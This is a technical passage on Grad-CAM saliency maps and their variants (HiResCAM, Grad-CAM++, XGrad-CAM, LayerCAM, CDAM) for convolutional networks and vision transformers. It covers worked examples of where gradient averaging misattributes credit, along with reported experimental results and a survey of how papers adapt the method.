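Grad-CAM replaces the weights $w_k^c$, which only some networks have, with averaged gradients, which are available in any convolutional network. The steps are:

1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps $A^k$ of the chosen layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the target score with respect to every activation in those maps.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map:
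$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$
4. Add the feature maps together with these weights, and replace negative totals with zero:
$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, and rescale it for display.

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer, so it requires less computation than even a plain gradient at the pixels.

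In a CAM-type network, raising one activation raises its feature map's mean by $1/Z$ of that amount. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, and the average gradient is the same. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map equals the CAM map divided by $Z$, and rescaling for display removes this difference. In the example above, the averaged gradients are 0.75 and −0.25, and the pre-ReLU map consists of the same contributions: 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5.

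The target score can be any differentiable output of the network. Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of a caption and the score of an answer to a question about a picture. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its cap.

### The layer, the grid and the ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its features are the most closely tied to whole objects of any layer with a spatial grid. They found that the maps got steadily worse at shallower layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. In a 200-layer residual network, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the network shrinks its grid.

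The last convolutional layer's grid is coarse. In VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth contours in the enlarged heatmap come from interpolation and add no information to the 196 original numbers. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to train a network that outlines objects, the network missed thin bicycles, a failure they attributed to the coarse grid.

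The ReLU sets every negative total to zero. In the four-cell example, it leaves 3 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, so the map doesn't show that the bottom row lowered the score. The map's values also add up to 3, although the logit is 2. If all the totals are negative, the map is blank. To show evidence against a class, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them, which makes the negative cells visible instead.

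Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. In a test with one guess and one crop per image, removing it raised the error in locating objects from 59.7% to 75.0%. Taking the absolute value of every gradient slightly reduced the error, from 59.7% to 58.2%, but this merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. Good localisation is therefore a doubtful reason to adopt a formula for explaining predictions. Selvaraju and colleagues also note that most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so the test can hardly show whether a method confuses two classes.

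Rescaling for display also hides how large a map's original values were, because it usually sets each map's peak to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the dog and cat imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" about $10^{-16}$. The map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise, but it also means that a convincing heatmap for a class doesn't indicate that the network predicts that class.

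### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues recover fine detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the output of guided backpropagation. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes and pointed ears inside the region that Grad-CAM highlights for "tiger cat".

The fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM comes from guided backpropagation, which breaks sensitivity (a), as an earlier section showed. Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" and "boxer", so the class affects Guided Grad-CAM mostly through the coarse Grad-CAM map. A later section covers a test with randomised weights that Grad-CAM passes and Guided Grad-CAM fails.

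### The original experiments

The main numerical test was the ImageNet localisation challenge, where a result counts only if both the class and the box are right. All figures are error rates in per cent:

| Method and network | Localisation, one guess | Localisation, five guesses | Classification, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 |
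| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

Grad-CAM located objects clearly better than plain gradients and c-MWP, a method that passes a signal backwards from the class score and divides it among competing units. It also narrowly beat CAM when each had one guess, but that lead came from its better classifier. Among correctly classified images, the box was right about 62% of the time for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM. Grad-CAM's main advantage over CAM was that it didn't require rebuilding and retraining the network.

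Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with paid online workers. In one, 43 workers saw visualizations made from photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and had to name the kind that each visualization explained. The study used 90 combinations of image and category, each shown with four methods and rated nine times. Workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. The improvement is large, but 61.2% is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

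In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring VGG-16. On average, workers favoured VGG-16 with both methods, slightly more with Guided Grad-CAM (1.27) than with guided backpropagation (1.00). Because the study compared only two networks, workers may have responded to some visual difference between the explanations that was unrelated to accuracy. Neither study tested the plain Grad-CAM heatmap that most people use today.

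To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion results. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than existing methods. It was more faithful on this test, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak, and patches that strongly affect the score often have low values in the map.

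The most useful example in the Grad-CAM paper was a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses, trained on 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the classifier was relying on gender. To test this, the researchers counted the men and women in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they retrained the classifier with added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

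### Where averaging fails

The average in step 3 does no harm in a network of the CAM type, where all gradients within a feature map are equal. In other networks they can differ from cell to cell. Consider one feature map with two cells, followed by a linear layer with a different weight for each:

$$S = 3A_1 - A_2, \qquad (A_1, A_2) = (1, 2)$$

The score is 1. The gradients are 3 and −1, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 1. This gives $(1, 2)$, which ranks the second cell above the first. But the second cell lowers the score, which would be 3 if that cell's activation were zero. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives $(3, -2)$, which has the right signs and adds up to the score.

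Because Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one number, it can stretch, shrink or reverse the map's pattern, but it can't change one part relative to another. Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. If the later layers use only the left half of a feature map, Grad-CAM still shows the activations on the right. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that the method then violates the dummy axiom for grid cells.

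In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier in which this error is easy to detect. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16 and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower nine of the 14 grid rows to the rest of the network. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore cannot affect any class score. After training on ImageNet, the network still included the right class in its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the zeroed weights.

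They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible strip. One set joins pieces of ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator. Their measure divides the size of the map within the strip by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. A uniform map would score 49%.

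| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The correct value is zero. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by the drop in score when that map is set to zero (*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, 2025). It uses no gradients, but it does about as badly as Grad-CAM because it also uses one weight per feature map.

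Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, for a small network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM gives positive values on average in the invisible region. This proof is weak evidence about trained networks, much weaker than the result from the trained classifier. With random weights, the total in each cell is as likely to be positive as negative, and the ReLU keeps only the positive totals, so the average has to be above zero wherever the feature maps are active.

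### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

If one fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the gradients are that layer's weights. Each product of a gradient and its activation is a term the network adds up to compute the logit, so the map sums to the logit minus the bias. A cell is positive exactly when it raises the score. In a CAM-type network, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same picture at the last convolutional layer.

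Standard ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets are of the CAM type, so the averaging failure does not occur at their last convolutional layer. It can occur at their earlier layers, and at the last convolutional layer of networks such as VGG-16. Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 before the two methods gave different maps.

Across 20 object classes, the distance between each map and the locations these modified networks used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 for Grad-CAM and was always 0 for HiResCAM. The zeros don't independently confirm HiResCAM's accuracy, because the reference was the same set of contributions that HiResCAM computes. The Grad-CAM distances do show that the averaging error occurs in trained networks and varies widely between classes.

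Grad-CAM covered the object slightly better than HiResCAM. Its average overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. In a survey, 42 online workers compared the two methods on 250 maps. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's patches to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM patch as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM patch in 14%.

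Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with the object should never be used to test an explanation, because the network may rely on the background. The same objection applies to the localisation results in the original Grad-CAM paper, which show that the maps help find objects but not whether they accurately reflect what the network used. In the survey, the method that departs from the network's computation produced the more attractive pictures.

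The invisible strip also exposed a weakness of HiResCAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the score. When the grid is enlarged to the size of the photograph, the masked rows cover most of the picture, but pixels in that area also influence the cells above, since each cell's activation depends on a wide area. HiResCAM therefore identifies exactly which grid cells the network used, but only roughly which pixels.

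### Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

Several other variants keep the feature maps and change what multiplies them. Write $g_{ij}$ for the gradient in one cell of a feature map and $T$ for the total of that map's activations. Applied to the two-cell example, and before the final ReLU, the methods give:

| Method | What multiplies each activation | Map | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | The average gradient in the feature map | (1, 2) | 3 |
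| XGrad-CAM | The same average, with more weight on active cells | (0.33, 0.67) | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | A combination of the positive gradients in the feature map | (0.27, 0.55) | 0.82 |
| LayerCAM | The cell's own gradient, or zero if it is negative | (3, 0) | 3 |
| HiResCAM | The cell's own gradient | (3, −2) | 1 |

Grad-CAM++ aims at pictures with several objects of the same class. Its formula contains second and third derivatives, but in a ReLU network, with the exponential of the logit as the target score, these reduce to powers of the gradient. Up to a common factor, the weight of a feature map becomes

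$$\sum_{g_{ij} > 0} \frac{g_{ij}}{2 + g_{ij}\,T}$$

The second term in the denominator limits the influence of feature maps that are already very active, so a small object is more likely to show up beside a large one. In the example, $T$ is 3 and the only positive gradient is 3, which gives $3/11$, or 0.27. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients, so it does not reduce to CAM even in a CAM-type network.

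XGrad-CAM comes from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), which set out to choose the weights by two axioms, sensitivity and conservation. Conservation is another name for completeness. The weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{T_k}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

In the example, this weight is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times 3 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Multiplying by the feature map cancels the division by $T_k$, so each feature map's total is the same as in HiResCAM. The map therefore adds up to the score, as completeness requires, but still gives the wrong cell the most credit. With a single feature map, any method that uses one positive weight must give the second cell twice as much credit as the first.

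*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, presents a method of the same name that gives every cell its own weight and is designed for both shallow and deep layers. Separate weights matter most at shallow layers, where a filter for edges responds to both the object and the background, so a single weight cannot separate them. The shallow grids are finer, and Jiang and colleagues combine maps from several layers to get sharper outlines.

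Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM removes negative gradients before adding up the feature maps. Suppose two feature maps contribute 2 and −5 in the same cell. HiResCAM gives −3, which the final ReLU turns into zero, while LayerCAM gives 2. LayerCAM can therefore highlight a cell that lowers the score overall. This may be acceptable for outlining objects, but it is a fault in an explanation.

### Which guarantees hold

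What can be proved depends on the part of the network that comes after the chosen layer:

| After the chosen layer | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | Each cell shows its exact contribution to the logit | The same |
| One fully connected layer | No guarantee | Each cell shows its exact contribution to the logit |
| Several layers with ReLUs between them | No guarantee | No guarantee for single cells |

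The exact contributions add up to the logit minus its bias only before the final ReLU and rescaling. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend networks from the first two rows.

HiResCAM's guarantee fails in the last row because the gradients there hold only for the current pattern of active ReLUs. HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels, so it fails in the same way when the function saturates. If the later layers compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A)$ and the activation $A$ is 2, the gradient is zero, so both maps are zero.

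Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness in general, for several reasons. Averaging changes the total, as in the example where the map sums to 3 and the score is 1. Constant terms in the later layers add to the score without belonging to any cell. The ReLU removes negative contributions, and rescaling changes the remaining total. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) makes similar objections to CAM, including that cells set to zero may still affect the prediction, which violates sensitivity.

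Grad-CAM lacks implementation invariance even in networks of the CAM type. Suppose the two cells of a small network contribute 3 and −2 to a logit of 1, with no bias. A second network has an additional feature map that equals 1 everywhere, with a weight of 6, and a bias of −6. The bias cancels the 6 that the new feature map adds to the logit, so both networks compute the same logit for every image. However, the new feature map raises each cell's contribution by 3, to 6 and 1. After the ReLU, the first network's map is $(3, 0)$ and the second's is $(6, 1)$, so the second cell is blank in one map and faintly highlighted in the other. *Keep CALM* uses a similar constant in its argument. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 would remove this particular difference, but not the dependence on internal layers in general.

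Some of these gaps close if one applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps themselves. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes a method of this kind, which treats each cell of the grid as a feature. With all activations at zero as the baseline, the map is

$$\sum_k A_{ij}^k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, d\alpha$$

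where $S_c(\alpha A)$ is the score that the later layers compute from the scaled activations. For the saturated example this gives 1, and for $3A_1 - A_2$ it gives $(3, -2)$. The cells sum to the change in score between zero activations and the actual ones, whatever differentiable layers follow, and a cell that the later layers ignore gets zero. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) also replaces Grad-CAM's gradients with terms based on Integrated Gradients, on the grounds that plain gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features.

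This method requires a backward pass for each point on the path. It also brings back the baseline problem, since a network may never produce feature maps that are zero everywhere. The guarantees cover only the layers after the feature maps, so two networks that compute the same function of the pixels can receive different attribution maps if they divide the computation differently between their early and late layers.

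## How is Grad-CAM adapted to transformers?

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose output has positions that match places in the image and channels that can each be given a weight. Convolutional feature maps have both. In a vision transformer, several tensors could replace them, so anyone adapting Grad-CAM has to choose a tensor, a block, a target score, a source for the gradients and a way to combine attention heads. The result is one number per patch, and these numbers still have to be turned into a heatmap.

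### Six tensors that could replace the feature maps

Wall and colleagues label six points on the route through a transformer block. In the table, $R$ is the sum of the block's input tokens and the result of its attention step, and MLP is the feed-forward network. The sizes are for ViT-Base, and the last column applies to networks that classify from [CLS] alone:

| Label | Tensor | Size | Gradient at the patch tokens in the last block |
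|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{F}_1$ | Tokens after the first normalisation | 197 × 768 | Non-zero |
| $\mathcal{F}_2$ | Attention matrices | 12 of 197 × 197 | Non-zero only in the [CLS] row |
| $\mathcal{F}_3$ | Output of each attention head | 12 of 197 × 64 | Zero |
| $\mathcal{F}_4$ | $R$ after the second normalisation | 197 × 768 | Zero |
| $\mathcal{F}_5$ | Output of the MLP | 197 × 768 | Zero |
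| $\mathcal{F}_6$ | Output of the block | 197 × 768 | Zero |

In the tensors with 768 columns, each patch token serves as a position and each column as a channel, so the original Grad-CAM formula carries over almost unchanged. If $\mathcal{F}_{ik}$ is entry $k$ of patch token $i$, the token-feature map is

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \mathcal{F}_{ik}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathcal{F}_{ik}}$$

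An attention matrix has no such columns. The usual choice for a classifier is the [CLS] row without its entry for [CLS] itself, and the 12 heads act as channels:

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \beta_h A^h_{\mathrm{CLS},i}\Big), \qquad \beta_h = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^h_{\mathrm{CLS},i}}$$

Both maps are heatmaps, but the first describes features stored at each patch, while the second describes the links between [CLS] and the patches.

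Wall and colleagues expect tensors taken after the attention step to be less closely tied to places in the image, because attention has mixed the tokens. This is a reason to prefer $\mathcal{F}_1$, but a weak one in a late block, because tokens that reach block 12 have already passed through 11 attention steps.

### Why patch tokens lose their gradient

After the attention step in the last block, the remaining operations (layer normalisation, the MLP and the additions) handle each token separately, so they move no information from patch tokens to [CLS]. If the classification head uses only [CLS], the score does not depend on the patch tokens after that step, and its gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point this out for the output of the last block in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and the same reasoning applies to $\mathcal{F}_3$,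 $\mathcal{F}_4$ and $\mathcal{F}_5$ in that block. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get its weights, so the weights are zero and the map is blank.

Cheng et al. (2025) contrast classifying from the class token alone with the global pooling of convolutional networks, and describe the other tokens in the last layer as untrained. Training does adjust the last block's weights, but the block's outputs for the patches don't affect the training loss.

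Some versions take the weights from the [CLS] token's gradient instead:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{CLS},k}}$$

This avoids the blank map but creates a worse problem at the output of the last block. The map there shows how far each patch token points in the direction that would raise the class score if [CLS] moved that way. But setting all 196 patch tokens to zero at that point would not change the score, so a bright patch looks like evidence for the class even though its token has no further effect on the score.

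The normalised tokens before the last attention step, $\mathcal{F}_1$, do have a usable gradient, because [CLS] collects information from them in that step. For one head, let $u_i$ be the normalised token of patch $i$, $a_i$ the attention weight that [CLS] gives it, $v_i$ its value and $q$ the query of [CLS]. The head's output for [CLS] is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to $o$, the chain rule gives

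$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial u_i} = a_i\left[\, W_V^\top g + \frac{g \cdot (v_i - o)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_K^\top q \,\right]$$

where $W_V$ and $W_K$ turn tokens into values and keys, and $d$ is the width of the head. The first term is the effect of changing what the patch passes on. The second is the effect of changing how much attention the patch receives. With 12 heads, the gradient is the sum of 12 such expressions.

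This explains why the *Introduction* to pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used software library, lists `model.blocks[-1].norm1` as the common choice of layer for vision transformers. That layer, which is $\mathcal{F}_1$ in the last block, is the last point before the patch tokens lose their influence on the score.

### Averaging over patches

The factor $a_i$ makes the gradient near zero for a patch that receives almost no attention from [CLS]. Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over all patches and applies the average to every patch, including that one.

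Suppose each token has a single feature, which attention passes on unchanged and which adds directly to the score. The features of two patches are 1 and 3, and [CLS] gives the first patch a weight of 0.8 and the second almost none. If we treat the attention weights as fixed, the gradients are 0.8 and about 0, with an average of about 0.4. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature by this average, so the map is 0.4 and 1.2. The second patch is three times as bright as the first, even though the first produced almost all of the score, because averaging the gradients causes the same error here as in convolutional Grad-CAM.

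Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, leave out the averaging. Their method, CDAM, also uses the tokens that enter the last attention layer, but it multiplies each entry by its own gradient:

$$M_i = \sum_k u_{ik}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial u_{ik}}$$

In the example, this gives 0.8 and 0. It is the same product HiResCAM uses for feature maps, and it keeps negative values. The product is exact only where the score depends linearly on the tokens, so Brocki and colleagues also offer a version that averages gradients along a path from zero to the actual tokens, as Integrated Gradients does.

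"Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers" reports that CDAM worked far better with layer-normalised tokens than with the same tokens before normalisation. This is expected, because doubling a token leaves its normalised version unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. In the last block, a patch token affects the score only through its normalised version, so scaling the token barely changes the score. If each entry of the unnormalised token is multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that entry, the products must therefore add up to almost exactly zero. CDAM uses this sum as the patch's value, so before normalisation it gives every patch a value near zero, however much the patch contributes.

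### The choice of block

To show how much these choices matter, Wall and colleagues ran a ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the network classified correctly. In each of the 12 blocks, they computed maps at all six locations with both patch-averaged and [CLS] weights, plus a map of the raw attention from [CLS]. That makes $12 \times 6 \times 2 + 12 = 156$ maps, though they say only "well over 100 plausible" maps. Some covered the dog, others covered its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate blocks often looked more convincing than those from the last block, where several with patch-averaged weights were nearly blank.

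The example shows that an author can pick a pleasing map from a large set without reporting the choice. One photograph cannot show how often the maps differ this much, and a map can look convincing without being faithful to the model.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, measured the effect of the block within a single method, BiCAM. It multiplies the attention that [CLS] gives a patch by the effect of that patch's value on the score, then sums over heads $h$ and blocks $l$ without a ReLU:

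$$M_i = \sum_l \sum_h a_i^{h,l}\, \big(g^{h,l} \cdot v_i^{h,l}\big)$$

They tested it with ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. Faithfulness here is the gap between two areas under the score curve, one from removing the least important patches first and one from removing the most important first:

| Blocks included | Overlap with the object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
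| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

Su and Luo use the last eight blocks, which give the best overlap, although using all 12 gives slightly better faithfulness. The temperature, which flattens the attention weights before they enter the formula, mattered even more. Overlap was 0.105 with the network's actual attention weights (a temperature of 1), 0.370 at a temperature of 2 and 0.206 at 3. Faithfulness rose from 0.447 to 0.463 to 0.490. They chose a temperature of 2, which is again the best setting for outlining objects, and it replaces the attention the network used with a smoother version.

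### Target scores and attention heads

For a classifier, the target is usually the logit or probability of one class. For models that combine images and text, it can also be, for example, the similarity between an image and a caption. CLIP is one such model, which encodes images and texts separately and compares the results. CLIP-ES, which uses CLIP to outline objects, compares the image with a description of every class and applies a softmax to the similarities. Wall and colleagues note that the weights then include competition between classes, as they do whenever the target is a probability.

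Some methods use a training loss as the target, which makes the sign of the gradient important. Luo, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) use an image–text matching loss, which falls as the match improves, in a segmentation method. As Wall and colleagues transcribe the formula, it keeps the attention entries where the gradient of this loss is positive. Read literally, those entries count against the match, so the formula makes sense only if the "loss" has the opposite sign.

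With attention matrices, the result also depends on whether the ReLU is applied before or after summing across heads. If two heads contribute 4 and −3 at the same patch, summing them first gives 1, while applying the ReLU to each head first gives 4. Both versions fit the description "Grad-CAM with heads as channels".

### From 196 numbers to a grid

The [CLS] token has no position in the image, so the software removes it. The other 196 tokens are ordered from left to right and top to bottom. With tokens, rows and columns numbered from zero, token $n$ goes to row $\lfloor n/14 \rfloor$ and column $n \bmod 14$, so token 30 goes to row 2, column 2.

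*XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace 🤗 Image Classification Models*, a tutorial for pytorch-grad-cam, gives code for a model with 145 tokens. The code drops the first token, arranges the other 144 in a 12 by 12 grid and moves the features to the position the library uses for channels. Some transformers, such as SegFormer, accept images of different sizes, so the code must compute the grid's dimensions for each image. DeiT, a vision transformer trained partly to imitate another network, has a distillation token as well as [CLS], and both must be left out of the grid.

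The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales it, usually with

$$\frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L)}$$

This is risky for networks with a zero-gradient problem. If the map is zero everywhere, the formula divides zero by zero. If rounding errors leave tiny positive values, the formula scales them up to full brightness, and they look like a real result.

Wall and colleagues stress that the reshaping is only for display. Each cell marks where a token started, not where its information came from.

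### Three adaptations compared

Three adaptations show how far apart methods called Grad-CAM can be. The first follows pytorch-grad-cam, the second is the "GradCAM" baseline in Chefer and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods, and the third comes from ALBEF, a model that learns from images paired with captions:

| Step | Reshaped patch tokens | [CLS] attention row | Cross-attention in ALBEF |
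|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Normalised tokens before the last attention step | Last block's attention from [CLS] to the patches | Attention from words to patches |
| Target | Class score | Class score | Score for whether image and caption match |
| Weight | One per feature, averaged over patches | One per head, averaged over patches | One per attention entry |
| Final sum | Over 768 features | Over 12 heads | Average over heads and words |

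Chefer and colleagues chose the [CLS] row because the gradients at the block's output are zero for all patches, and they describe it as the best way they found to apply Grad-CAM. The gradient for one entry of this row is $g \cdot v_i$, the effect of that patch's value on the score. The formula with heads as channels averages this gradient over patches, so it weights each head by the average effect of a patch. The map therefore shows which patches the heads attend to, but not how each patch's own value affects the score.

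For example, take one head and two patches. [CLS] gives them attention weights of 0.2 and 0.6, and the effects of their values are 3 and −1:

| Version | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] row with the average gradient | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Each entry times its own gradient, if positive | 0.6 | 0 |
| Each entry times its own gradient, signs kept (as in BiCAM, without its temperature) | 0.6 | −0.6 |

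The average gradient is 1, so the first version reproduces the attention weights and favours the patch that lowers the score. With several heads, the average gradients can still make the map depend on the class, because different heads matter for different classes. Chefer and colleagues found that this was the only baseline whose maps differed between classes, but they did not find the maps convincing.

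Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) use this version as a baseline in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, where they state that their Grad-CAM follows the earlier comparison. Their "Grad-CAM" results therefore concern the [CLS] row and may not hold for reshaped patch tokens.

### Cross-attention in models of images and text

In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. In ALBEF, the queries come from words and the keys and values from image patches, so the attention matrix has one row per word and one column per patch. The output then has one row per word and no image positions. Wall and colleagues conclude that only two tensors in such a layer can be turned into a picture: the normalised image tokens that enter it and the attention matrix.

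ALBEF's method computes how well an image and a caption match, takes the gradient of that score with respect to the cross-attention in the third layer of the encoder that combines them, and averages the results over heads and words. Plug-and-Play VQA, a system that answers questions about images, uses a closely related formula, which Wall and colleagues give in full:

$$\mathrm{rel}(i) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{j}\sum_{h} \max\!\left(0,\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^h_{ji}}\right) A^h_{ji}$$

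Here $s$ is the similarity between image and text, $j$ runs over words, $h$ over the $H$ heads and $i$ over patches. The formula is an attention map filtered by gradients. It omits the averaging of gradients over the image, which was the central idea of the original method. Wall and colleagues consider the boundary between attention visualisation and Grad-CAM unclear.

ALBEF has a second version of Grad-CAM for the similarity between separately encoded images and captions. It uses the [CLS] row of self-attention in the last layer of the image encoder. According to Wall and colleagues, the ALBEF paper reports that the cross-attention version picks out image regions more finely because its encoder models how the words and image relate.

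Leaving out the average over words gives a separate map for each word, showing, for example, which patches supported "dog" and which supported "bed". But if the model computes the matching score from a [CLS] token in the text, the zero-gradient problem can return for the other words in late layers. One remedy takes the weight for each head from the text's [CLS] row and applies it to the chosen word's attention. The map then shows the word's attention to each patch, weighted by how much each head mattered to [CLS], but it doesn't measure the word's own effect on the score.

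Wall and colleagues illustrate this with BLIP, another image–text model, and the caption "A dog on a white bed". The maps changed with the word and the layer. Middle layers tended to give more localised maps. In late layers, the maps for words other than [CLS] became diffuse or disappeared.

The plain average over words is also questionable because it counts "a" as much as "dog". For this reason, IteRPrimE, a method that outlines the object named in a phrase, gives more weight to the main words.

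### Networks without a [CLS] token

The zero-gradient problem does not arise in networks that average their final tokens, because every token then affects the score. If a single linear layer follows the average, the guarantee for CAM-type convolutional networks also applies. When Grad-CAM is computed on the tokens that enter the average, its value for each token before the ReLU is exactly proportional to that token's contribution to the logit.

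Swin transformers are of this type. They compute attention within windows and merge neighbouring tokens between stages, so, much like a convolutional network, they keep a spatial grid that shrinks with depth. For a standard image, Swin-Base ends with 49 tokens of 1,024 features each, arranged in a 7 by 7 grid.

pytorch-grad-cam nevertheless lists the first normalisation in the last block for Swin too, although the zero-gradient problem is absent. Attention and an MLP still follow that point, so the guarantee does not apply there. The tokens after the final normalisation would be the better choice for anyone who wants exact contributions. Those contributions belong to tokens, however, not to individual pixels.

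Averaging can also be added to a network that normally uses [CLS]. CLIP-ES compared the two on CLIP, using the normalised tokens of the last block as the feature maps. It found that averaging the patch tokens gave more complete and accurate outlines, while [CLS] gave sharper ones. Averaging is useful for outlining objects, but it has a drawback as an explanation, because CLIP doesn't normally make its predictions from averaged tokens.

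Hybrid networks, which combine convolutions with attention, may contain ordinary convolutional feature maps. Grad-CAM can run on these without adaptation, but it then explains the result only in terms of the layer that produced them.

### What published papers report

Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar on 17 April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 candidates from three open sources, read through them and found 175 that actually apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. They sorted these by how the papers support the adaptation:

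| Support for the adaptation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cites only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Justifies the adaptation or cites work it follows | 26 | 15% |
| Cites work on transformers but does not say it used that method | 18 | 10% |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam repository | 17 | 10% |
| Cites nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced or adequately specified a distinct method. The other 13 each adopted one of these methods, with eight following ALBEF and three following Chefer and colleagues. Most of the 13 methods appear in only one paper in the sample.

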